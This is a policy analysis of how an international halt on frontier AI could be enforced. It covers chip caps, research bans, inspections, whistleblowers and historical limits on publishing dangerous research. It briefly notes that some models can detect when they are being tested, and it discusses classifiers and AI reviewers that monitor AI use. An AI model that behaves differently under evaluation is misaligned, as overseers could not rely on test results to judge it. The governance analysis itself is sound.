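A production limit would directly hurt Taiwan and South Korea, home to TSMC and the leading memory companies, and the Netherlands, home to ASML. None of the three would have a seat on the Executive Council at first. Nvidia's 2026 chips would be worth more than $230 billion at roughly $40,000 each, the price Epoch AI uses for a B300. The market research firm IDC expects worldwide investment in AI infrastructure to exceed $1 trillion by 2029, up from $318 billion in 2025, according to *Weekly*.

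Even the mild cap in the November draft would cut chip production sharply. The companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and might add 35 million in 2026. If chips last five years, replacing all 55 million would take 11 million a year, less than a third of current output. In the first years of a halt, when most chips were new, hardly any would need replacing.

Some of this loss would occur without a cap, because a ban on large training runs would reduce demand for chips. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. Google and Meta also develop frontier models, but much of the world's computing power is used for other work, and its owners would still want more.

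A cap would mainly sacrifice inference. The world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Improvements in chips' memory and the connections between them help explain the difference, so a freeze on chip design would sacrifice part of this growth even without a limit on production. People would keep their existing AI services, but those services could not reach many more users or handle much longer tasks. The forum proposal accepts a cost in the trillions of dollars and a probable recession, arguing that stopping later would cost even more because the economy is growing more dependent on AI spending.

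### What earlier production limits achieved

Governments have limited production of a valuable technology before. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It weights each chemical by how much ozone it destroys, much as a cap in H100-equivalents would weight chips by their capacity. It also restricts trade with countries that have not joined. Production and use of these chemicals have fallen by about 98% since 1990, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

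The Montreal Protocol succeeded partly because manufacturers found affordable substitutes for CFCs in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. Nothing comparable could replace AI chips. Scientists could also check compliance by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018, they reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the 2018 report. Hidden chips leave no such trace, and a delay of several years would be far too long to catch a training run that takes days.

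The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a closer precedent for an arms-control agreement on chips. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the total tonnage of their battleships, declared what they had and scrapped ships that the treaty listed by name. They also agreed to build no new ones for ten years, with a few exceptions. This stopped an expensive race in battleships for more than a decade. The navies then competed in heavy cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. Similarly, a cap on the number of chips that ignored their quality would encourage countries to compete by making better chips.

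The Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and the United States each, and many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. Its rivals had time to react because a battleship took years to build. If a country left an AI halt with its chip factories still running, its rivals would have only a few months.

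A cap based on current production would give China a much worse ratio than Japan's, since Huawei makes about one H100-equivalent for every 26 that Nvidia makes. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will refuse any deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place. China might find equal allowances more acceptable. But if each side were allowed 5 million H100-equivalents a year, Chinese companies would have room to grow while American ones gave up most of their new supply.

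## Could a ban on AI research be enforced, and how intrusive would it be?

Research into better algorithms has no fixed site, a few people can do it, and much of it needs little equipment, whereas a chip factory costs billions of dollars and stays in one place. Eight H100 chips were enough to develop about half of the innovations that Barnett studied. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size worldwide.

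Nuclear weapons programmes leave inspectors more physical evidence than AI research does, since only the chips and data centres used in AI research leave much of a physical trace. An underground nuclear test shakes the ground, and the international sensor network built to detect such explosions detected all six of North Korea's known tests, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Enriching uranium takes a plant full of centrifuges. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) credits the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), helped by satellites and intercepted communications, with keeping the odds of an undetected weapons programme low for much of the period since the Cold War.

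Research can still be detected. Scientists keep records of their ideas and experiments, and investigators can search them. Advancing the frontier also eventually requires testing methods at scale, and a big cluster is easier to detect than a small one. Few people have the skills to do this research, and MIRI's drafts rely heavily on monitoring them.

### What Article IX asks governments to do

Under Article IX, each country would put a national agency in charge of the research rules. The agency would get to know the researchers and organisations working close to the forbidden areas, tell them where the limits are, and impose penalties severe enough to deter violations. The drafts do not specify the penalties, but Scher and colleagues point to the prison terms in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. They add that governments might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence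 as a crime against humanity.

The agency would also run a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries. Suppose a hospital's engineers, while improving a program that reads X-rays, find a method that would make general-purpose models far cheaper to train. They would report it to the agency, which would try to keep it from spreading and would inform the international Research Controls division. This gives honest researchers a way to disclose such discoveries, but it also collects the most useful forbidden ideas in one place. Because every member state is represented in that division, a badly protected system could spread those ideas.

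Article IX then lists checks the division could carry out across borders. In both drafts, these include interviewing researchers who used to work on restricted topics or now work on similar ones, monitoring their employment, and stationing auditors inside high-risk organisations such as former AI companies. The September draft also includes tracking the researchers' whereabouts. Its interviewers and auditors would come from MIRI's proposed international agency, while those in the November draft would come from the United States and China. All of these checks are optional, so the system's intrusiveness would depend on what officials chose later.

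The November draft allows a researcher's home government to oversee the interview and prevent misconduct. This would protect scientists from bullying by foreign officials. But a Chinese scientist might then have to answer questions from American officials in front of a Chinese official, and would be unlikely to mention a secret state project.

Governments have done similar things before. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. As a precedent for monitoring employment, Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. The centre worked by giving scientists an income. A halt might need to do something similar for AI researchers, because a ban would put many of them out of work, and inspectors can track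 people much more easily while they work for known companies.

### How many people would inspectors have to watch?

Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named in six developers' reports on their models. They raised this to about 5,000 to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that do not publish such lists. A much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, may be critical to frontier development. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust to develop a frontier model with a very large computing budget.

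The table shows how much work it would take to interview everyone in each group once a year, assuming a team of interviewers can see two people a day for 250 days.

| Group | Estimated size | Teams of interviewers |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier models | Hundreds | 1 or 2 |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | About 5,000 | 10 |
| Attendees of the top AI conferences | About 70,000 | 140 |
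| Employees of the main chip companies | About 1 million | 2,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | 20,000 for every 10 million people |

Any large government could easily interview the company staff. It could also interview the conference attendees, but most of them do work that nobody wants to restrict, so inspectors would spend nearly all their time on innocent people. No government could interview everyone with basic skills. For the chip industry, Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring companies instead of their employees, because a small group could not make advanced chips by itself.

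These numbers describe the field in 2025. During a twenty-year halt, many of today's leading researchers would retire, and some of the people who could replace them are now students. The drafts would prohibit teaching banned research, which would slow the spread of skills, but the list of people worth monitoring would still change every year.

A ban could delay AI research considerably even if inspectors did not catch everyone, because most researchers want legal, paid work and investors avoid illegal projects. Scher expects a ban to cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. Under the square-root formula for research, with computing power for experiments unchanged, cutting labour to 10% would lengthen the time needed to close a hundredfold gap from 4.2 years to about 13, and cutting it to 1% would lengthen it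 to 42. These estimates assume that people, rather than AI systems, still do the research.

### What changes when AI systems do the research

Once AI systems can do the research without much human help, the number of human researchers matters much less. Scher observes that AI research now needs both experts and computing power, but would then need only computing power. Anyone with a capable model can copy it, and some models are small enough to run on consumer hardware.

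Automation would also remove potential witnesses. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* warns that language models may soon replace some of the skilled people a country needs to design and hide a nuclear bomb. A secret AI project could likewise need fewer staff, leaving fewer people for intelligence agencies to recruit and fewer who might report it.

Monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. In a declared data centre, automated classifiers could scan users' prompts and the model's outputs and flag anything that looks like forbidden research. Governments could also restrict chips to running approved models. But running a model takes relatively few chips, so Scher thinks this monitoring would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster.

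Another approach is to prevent developers from training models that are good at AI research. Scher suggests, for example, limiting code to 5% of a new model's training data and requiring the model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. These limits would make new models less useful to ordinary programmers. They would also come late, since AI systems already lead a good part of the research at Anthropic. Inspectors would have to deal with the capable models that already exist, and they cannot yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

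### Checking what goes into a training run

The November draft's whitelist of approved training methods also provides an indirect check on research. If inspectors found an unlisted method in a supervised run, they could stop the run without knowing who had invented the method or where, or judging how dangerous it was.

Scher considers this kind of review especially valuable because large clusters are much easier to find than small ones. A secret group might develop a method on a few chips but want a large cluster to get the full benefit. If inspectors review everything the large clusters train, the group cannot use its discovery there. The review does not cover training in a secret data centre, so it depends on tracking chips.

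Companies would worry about exposing their code to foreign inspectors. An AI reviewer could protect trade secrets by reading the code and reporting only possible violations. Inspectors would then have to verify that the reviewer was given the right code every time and could recognise a forbidden method.

Inspectors could also test finished models. If models trained with the permitted amount of computation became much more capable, somebody would probably have improved the methods or the data. But researchers are bad at predicting how capable a model will be, and some models can now detect when they are being tested, so a surprising result would justify an investigation but would not prove a violation.

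### American and Chinese inspectors in each other's laboratories

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the United States and China verify a deal through "whole-lab inspection", in which each country would send inspectors into the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, question employees, and examine the hardware, but they could not change anything. This approach relies on people, whereas some sceptics argue that a deal must wait for technology that can verify compliance without revealing secrets.

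AI companies already do much of the necessary monitoring. According to AI Frontiers, most record their employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and save logs of their experiments. Inspectors could use AI to search these records, starting with the jobs that use the most computing power. AI Frontiers argues that inspectors could enforce fairly detailed rules, such as limits on automated research or on the skills that post-training is allowed to improve.

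The obvious drawback is that each country would see the other's trade secrets. AI Frontiers argues that spies can already steal most of them, because staff change jobs often and companies protect their research poorly. That may be true, but a halt is also meant to keep dangerous methods from spreading, and giving a rival's inspectors the code would spread them further. Scher's automated reviewer would avoid some of this exposure.

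Whole-lab inspection suits a slowdown better than a full halt, because in a slowdown the best researchers stay at a few companies where inspectors can watch them, while a halt might disperse them. Inspections would also reveal little about projects outside those companies, and AI Frontiers relies on chip records, satellite images and electricity use to find those projects.

The AI Futures Project is less confident about that last step. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it published in 2026, describes a deal under which the United States and China would keep developing AI slowly while verifying each other's work. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan, report that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. The project also estimated how much computing power a competent Chinese effort to divert chips could obtain, if it began a year before the deal, without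 the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, is between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. If the world has 55 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, even 0.1% would be 55,000, thousands of times what many of Barnett's innovations needed.

*Additional research for Plan A* suggests that a version of the plan that relied mainly on limiting computing power would be easier to enforce than one that limited algorithms. This supports controlling chips first, but MIRI's reason for also restricting research still applies.

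Governments could start developing these methods before they agree on a halt. In August 2026, the American think tank IFP recommended that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying limits on automated research.

### Could a country hide a research programme?

Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice most large projects, because these involve many researchers and chips, but they concede that a small project might escape notice. Work on an alternative to deep learning is MIRI's most speculative worry about research, and it would also be the hardest to police, because a few people might be able to do it on ordinary computers.

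The Soviet biological weapons programme casts doubt on the claim about large projects. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, several times as many as the AI companies on MIRI's list employ. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a violation but did not grasp the size of the programme until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

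The case shows that a closed state can keep a large research programme going for many years despite a treaty and a deadly accident. It does not show that inspections would fail, because the convention had no inspectors. Successful detection elsewhere is only partly reassuring, because the historical record leaves out any programme that stayed secret. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* gives some reasons to think that few nuclear programmes did. For instance, a country that wants nuclear weapons as a deterrent has to let its enemies know it has them. A group secretly building superintelligence would have no such reason to reveal itself.

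Pasechnik's defection also supports MIRI's emphasis on whistleblowers. Article X would protect people who report violations from dismissal, prosecution and violence, cancel any confidentiality agreement that prevented them from reporting, and offer asylum to them and their families. Scher suggests also offering rewards, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher and colleagues warn that some governments might see such rewards as paying their citizens to betray them.

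Other specialists also consider informants important. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection as one of four ways to verify what AI developers do, along with human audits and checks built into software and hardware. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make human sources more important by flooding other channels with noise and disinformation.

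Some people inside AI companies would probably report violations. IFP reports that over 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a July 2026 call for the US government to build the capacity to slow automated research. But signing a public letter in California is much safer than exposing a military project in China, and asylum helps only those who can leave the country.

A whistleblower's report could lead to a challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. Both drafts require the country to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but it need not accept more than 20 such inspections a year. The September draft requires a majority vote of the Executive Council for an inspection, while the November draft would let the United States or China veto an inspection of its own territory. Each would still receive all the data that the technical staff collect and could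 keep using its own spies and satellites. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a stronger right to demand inspections, with no veto for the inspected country, but no member has ever used it.

### Surveillance of scientists

These checks would require governments to keep files on people who have done nothing wrong. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the tracking of researchers, the monitoring of training runs and the centralisation of hardware. They also list political repression, the suppression of legitimate research and leaks of sensitive information as risks. A government that already jails dissidents would gain an internationally approved reason to question its scientists and, under the September draft, to track where they go.

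Whistleblower channels intrude very little. Scher's more drastic options include monitoring software on researchers' work devices, secure workplaces where personal phones are banned, undercover operations, and lie detectors. The US National Research Council concluded in 2003 that scientists had not shown that lie detectors are reliable for screening. Scher replies that even weak signals could prompt further investigation.

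Screening researchers for banned work is risky when violators are rare. Suppose ten of the 70,000 conference attendees are doing banned research, and a screening test catches 90% of violators but also flags 5% of everyone else. It would identify nine violators and about 3,500 innocent people. If everyone flagged then faced a search or lost a job, the test would do far more harm than people might expect from its 90% detection rate.

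MIRI replies that building superintelligence would be worse for freedom. Scher and colleagues argue that if somebody built one that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. A halt would give societies time to prepare for that. They also point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and limits the publication of nuclear research. To prevent abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries.

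This is a reasonable answer to people who want no halt at all. It is weaker against those who accept a halt but want to enforce it only through chips, because their plan would also prevent superintelligence for a time without keeping files on scientists. MIRI's better argument against them is that, without limits on research, governments might eventually have to monitor everyone's computer, which is more intrusive than monitoring several thousand specialists. How much surveillance of researchers is justified therefore depends partly on how fast algorithms would improve without it.

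Automated research makes this trade-off worse, because inspectors would also need to monitor what people ask AI systems to do. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay criticizing the AI Futures Project's plan, objects that governments would have physical access to almost everything people do with AI. If most businesses, engineers and politicians worked with AI, this access would cover most of what matters in society. The plan reserves a small amount of capacity, 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, for consumer services that keep no records, but the essay argues that governments would probably not respect even this exemption.

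A member of the AI Futures Project replied that surveillance would be worse under most other plans. Under Plan A, more companies and countries would have advanced AI, and the public could see how developers trained it. The member conceded that governments could begin with Plan A and then switch to a more authoritarian version. MIRI's safeguards have a similar weakness. In the November draft, the "several countries" that control the system number only two at first, and one of them is authoritarian.

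Scher's preferred design would be less intrusive because software would do the reading and alert a person only when it found a likely violation. No person would read most users' data, but those users would have to trust two governments not to change the settings.

### Acting against violators

If a government suspects a violation, Article XI lets it demand an explanation, which the other country must provide within five days. The Executive Council can then order more monitoring, require the country to give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. Next, under Article XII, members should try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council before they resort to sabotage or military force, except in an emergency. A country that uses force must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and other members agree not to retaliate against a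 measured response.

The Executive Council would review each use of force afterwards, but under the November draft the United States or China could block a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

Scher and colleagues defend these provisions as a deterrent and cite precedents that include Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. Those attacks had physical targets, and Article XII also directs force at chips and facilities. Such attacks make sense against an illegal data centre, but they would not erase an algorithm that people already know.

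Evidence about research would usually be weaker, too. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* observes that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, while the warning of dangerous AI might be a disputed judgement by a panel of experts. Proof that a laboratory's research was aimed at superintelligence would probably have to come from documents, code and informants. Such evidence can be wrong, as it was when the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because of intelligence about weapons programmes that did not exist. A safer version of Article XII would reserve force for cases with physical evidence, such as an undeclared data centre, and use inspections and sanctions for violations of the research rules.

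## Have governments managed to limit publication of dangerous research before?

Governments can't destroy a published algorithm by force, so a halt that restricts research would have to stop people from publishing dangerous methods. Article VIII of MIRI's drafts would treat publishing or teaching banned research as a violation. Scientists and governments have tried to limit publication in nuclear physics, cryptography and biology. Some of those limits lasted for years, and others failed within weeks.

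### Nuclear fission, 1939–1945

In early 1939, physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium atom. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction would be possible, and perhaps a bomb. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, tried to persuade physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. By early April, groups at Columbia University and in Washington had agreed to hold back their papers, and leading British physicists supported the plan. Journals would still receive each paper, to record who had made the discovery first, but would delay printing it.

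Frédéric Joliot's three-person team in Paris refused, which was enough to break the pact. Joliot believed in open science, doubted that every laboratory would keep the pact, and worried that losing the credit would cost the team funding for nuclear power research. An inaccurate press release had also convinced the team that the main result was already public in America. On 22 April 1939, *Nature* printed their estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. Physicists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, which began official research.

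Szilard had more success in 1940, when Europe was at war. Columbia's George Pegram asked Enrico Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs so few neutrons that it could be used in a reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong, rejected carbon and relied on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's measurement could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

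That June, two physicists in Berkeley published the first step toward making plutonium, not noticing that their work had any connection to bombs. The protests helped the physicist Gregory Breit win support for a committee that reviewed fission papers before journals printed them. Participation was voluntary, and Breit told journal editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. The US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, calls the arrangement very successful. The arrangement was still nominally in effect in June 1945, but so many physicists had moved to war work that there was almost nothing left to review.

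In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing. He took this as a sign that the Americans were probably building a bomb and warned Stalin. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, later gave Soviet intelligence the design of the plutonium bomb.

Fermi's measurement resembles an algorithmic improvement in that a small piece of knowledge could save a rival years of work. But a country that had it would still have needed a lot of uranium and a large industrial programme, whereas a better training method might need only a few chips. Szilard proposed extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications, because their careers depended on publishing. AI researchers would face the same problem.

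### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

After the war, Congress made nuclear secrecy compulsory. In April 1946, a committee added the secrecy provision to the bill that became the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, according to the nuclear-history blog Restricted Data (2013). The Act defined "restricted data" as all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except data that the new Atomic Energy Commission decided it could safely release. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) explains that such information is essentially "born classified", even if a scientist with no government connection thinks of it.

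Anyone who disclosed restricted data with reason to believe it would help a foreign nation faced up to ten years in prison, or possibly the death penalty if they intended to injure the United States. Anyone who invented something useful for making a bomb had 60 days to report it to the commission. Engineers would similarly report accidental discoveries under Article IX of MIRI's drafts.

The act is the closest legal model for Article VIII, and its central idea has lasted eighty years, although Congress loosened the rules in 1954 to allow a civilian nuclear industry. The act came too late to stop Fuchs, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb in 1949. Other countries took much longer, and by 1979 only five countries had a hydrogen bomb. Secrecy doesn't fully explain this slow spread, because governments also guarded uranium and plutonium, and a country that learned the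 design still had to obtain the material.

The US government has rarely used the act against private researchers. In 2001, the Department of Energy classified a privately developed method of enriching uranium, the first such case in over twenty years, according to Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001). An official later told Secrecy News of at least one other case. People who handle restricted data usually work for the government or its contractors and have agreed to keep it secret. Most frontier AI researchers work for private companies, so a similar law for AI would depend on a power that officials have rarely used.

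### *United States v. The Progressive*

In 1979, *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print an article by freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had relied on public sources. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin blocked publication of the technical parts.

The judge, Robert Warren, accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, since it takes a large industrial base and many skilled people. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would damage free speech but a later court could correct the error, whereas wrongly allowing publication could contribute to a nuclear war, which nobody could reverse.

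Anyone who believes that superintelligence could cause human extinction can apply Warren's reasoning to AI. It would be harder to show that a single paper would do direct, immediate and irreparable harm, as Warren found Morland's article would. Most improvements in training methods are small, and the danger comes from their combined effect.

The magazine remained under court order for six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc* recounts that the government gave up after newspapers published the information, and that the article appeared that November. MIRI notes that the Supreme Court thereby lost a chance to decide whether information can constitutionally be secret from birth. The leak defeated the court order but gave no one a hydrogen bomb, because a reader still needed the industry that Warren had described. Publishing a training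 method would be more serious, since anyone with enough chips could use it.

### Cryptography

Cryptography, the science of codes, is a closer parallel to AI efficiency research than nuclear physics is, because cryptography and AI research both produce algorithms that people can copy and run. Until the 1970s, little cryptography research took place outside the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. University researchers then began inventing powerful methods, and the government tried to control their work through patents, grants and export rules.

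An American patent secrecy order forbids an inventor to disclose an invention. In *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the House Committee on Government Operations found that the number of orders in force, across all fields, had fluctuated between 4,100 and 5,100 for twenty years. No court had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate. According to MIRI, hundreds of orders have covered cryptography.

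In 1978, the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, to keep an encryption device secret or face two years in prison. It withdrew the order that June after a public outcry (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*). The National Science Foundation then required the recipient of one of its cryptography grants to show it any results that might need classifying and to wait up to 60 days before publishing them. MIT, another researcher's university, objected to the wording of this requirement and negotiated a different clause.

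A voluntary system caused less trouble. From about 1980, authors could send papers to the NSA before publication and were free to ignore its advice. By 1982, the agency had reviewed about 46 papers and found problems with two, both settled amicably. The National Research Council reported in 1996 that the system was still running and had apparently done no lasting harm to research. But it had not kept strong cryptography out of public hands, and the NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper would be published anyway.

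Wallerstein doubted that the system would suit other fields. Cryptography then had a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood their work. NeurIPS, one of several large AI conferences, received about 21,500 submissions in 2025. If reviewers objected to the same share of papers as the NSA did, they would need to resolve more than 900 cases from that conference alone. The share would probably be higher, because making models better or cheaper is a central aim of the field.

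The longest fight was over exports. The government classified strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. The rules eventually counted posting an encryption program on the internet as an export if foreigners could download it. They normally exempted a printed book containing the program, but not the same text on a floppy disk.

The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued in 1995 after the State Department required him to get a licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. He won several rulings, the last from a federal appeals court in 1999. New rules in January 2000 made publicly available encryption code "effectively freely exportable", according to *The Applied Cryptography Case*, an account by a plaintiff in a similar lawsuit. In 2003, a judge dismissed Bernstein's case without deciding whether the remaining rules were constitutional, because the government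 had promised not to enforce several of them (*The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*, 2003).

Commercial demand did at least as much as the lawsuits to end the restrictions. Banks and online shops needed strong encryption, and American software companies did not want to lose customers to foreign competitors. The government also could not reverse leaks. Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it spread abroad over the internet while prosecutors were deciding whether to charge him. They dropped the case in 1996.

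### Recombinant DNA and bird flu

In July 1974, a group of leading biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these rules into guidelines in 1976 for the research it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

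Asilomar shows that scientists can agree to stop, and they generally kept to the pause. But the pause restricted experiments, not publication, and lasted only months. Competition made some scientists less willing to comply even with the looser rules that followed. In 1977, a team in San Francisco racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA before the NIH had certified it as safe. AI researchers facing a halt of several decades would have far less reason to wait.

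In 2011, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each led a team that altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. That December, a US advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to omit the details needed to repeat the work. Flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments and later extended it to a year. Officials could not find a practical way to share the details only with people who needed them. The board reversed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

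The US government later restricted the research through its funding. In October 2014, it paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza or the viruses behind SARS and MERS more dangerous, and it lifted the pause in December 2017 after adopting a new review process. Laboratories with other funding could continue. A similar pause would have little effect on leading AI companies, which fund their own research.

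### Why some limits lasted

| Case | Who had to cooperate | Physical bottleneck | Researchers' consent | Commercial demand | What one leak could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission pact, 1939 | A few laboratories | Uranium and large plants | Incomplete | Some, for nuclear power | End the pact |
| Fission review, 1940–1945 | American physicists and journals | Uranium and large plants | Strong, because of the war | Little | Help a rival that could build plants |
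| Atomic Energy Act, from 1946 | Mainly government staff and contractors | Uranium and large plants | Usually a condition of the job | Moderate | Help a rival that could build plants |
| *The Progressive*, 1979 | One magazine | Uranium and large plants | None | Little | End the court order |
| Encryption exports, to 2000 | Programmers everywhere | None | Weak | Strong | Spread the method worldwide |
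| Asilomar, 1974–1975 | Molecular biologists | Skills and laboratories | Strong | Little at first | Not tested; it did not limit publication |
| H5N1 papers, 2011–2012 | Two teams and two journals | Specialised laboratories | Divided | Little | Reveal the method |
| AI efficiency research | Thousands of specialists | Chips, but mainly for large runs | Divided | Very strong | Spread the method worldwide |

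The 1939 pact failed even though it needed only a handful of laboratories to agree, because one refused. A physical bottleneck helped sustain the nuclear limits that lasted, and voluntary limits worked best when researchers agreed with their purpose. These cases are too few and too different to prove a rule, but they suggest that secrecy causes the longest delay when anyone who learns the secret would still need something scarce to use it.

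For an AI halt, the scarce input would have to be chips. Keeping methods secret and inspecting large clusters would reinforce each other, as secrecy and guarding uranium did. Secrecy would be much less effective for a method that works on sixteen H100s, which would be more like the case of cryptography.

### What American law allows

US courts apply the First Amendment most strictly to prior restraint, which means stopping a publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. They presume that a prior restraint is unconstitutional unless the government can justify it. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court allowed for a few exceptions, such as blocking the publication of troop movements in wartime. In 1971, it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. A general ban on publishing better AI training methods would be far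 broader than anything the Court has accepted.

Computer code is a harder case because it both expresses an idea and makes a machine do something. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of the three judges held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. They ruled against the export restrictions on encryption code because officials had almost unlimited discretion, could delay a decision indefinitely and did not have to defend it in court. The dissenting judge thought that encryption code was mainly a tool and that exporting it was closer to conduct than to speech.

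That opinion no longer counts as a precedent, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it in September 1999 to rehear the case and never did. The leading decision is *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code but left room for the government to justify restrictions on national security grounds. Neither court considered the weights of an AI model, which are billions of numbers. Nobody can read them as an explanation of anything, so a ban on releasing them would probably be easier to defend than a ban on papers.

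The Ninth Circuit's reasoning suggests what a lawful review system might look like. Under the Supreme Court's tests for licensing speech, officials must decide within a short fixed time and prove that the restriction is justified, and a court must be able to review their decision quickly. Article VIII would be hard to fit into such a system, since an international division would set the boundaries of banned research and could change them at any time. A treaty would not solve this problem, because the Supreme Court has held since 1957 that treaties cannot override constitutional rights.

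The government has more freedom over its own money and can decline to fund a line of research, but it has less freedom to fund research and then censor the results. In 1991, a federal court struck down an NIH contract clause that required Stanford University to get approval before publishing preliminary findings. Export controls are easier to apply to chips, devices and finished products than to ideas, as Bernstein's case showed.

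Rules about conduct are even safer legally. A law against running large training jobs with unapproved methods does not stop anyone from describing those methods. MIRI's proposed whitelist of approved training techniques would therefore be easier to defend in US courts than its proposed ban on publishing.

Some governments outside the United States have more power to restrict publication. The European Convention on Human Rights permits restrictions on speech that are necessary for national security. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending the H5N1 paper to *Science*. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but a higher court set that ruling aside in 2015. China's government can classify research as a state secret, and in 2020 it added some recommendation algorithms to its list of technologies that need an export licence. A publication ban could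 therefore take effect immediately in China while American researchers were still challenging it in court.

### What a publication limit would change now

The leading American companies already withhold much of what such a ban would cover. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, design, training data or training method, or the computing power used. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Developers scored an average of 40 out of 100 in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by academic researchers, down from 58 the year before, though the two editions covered different companies and used different criteria.

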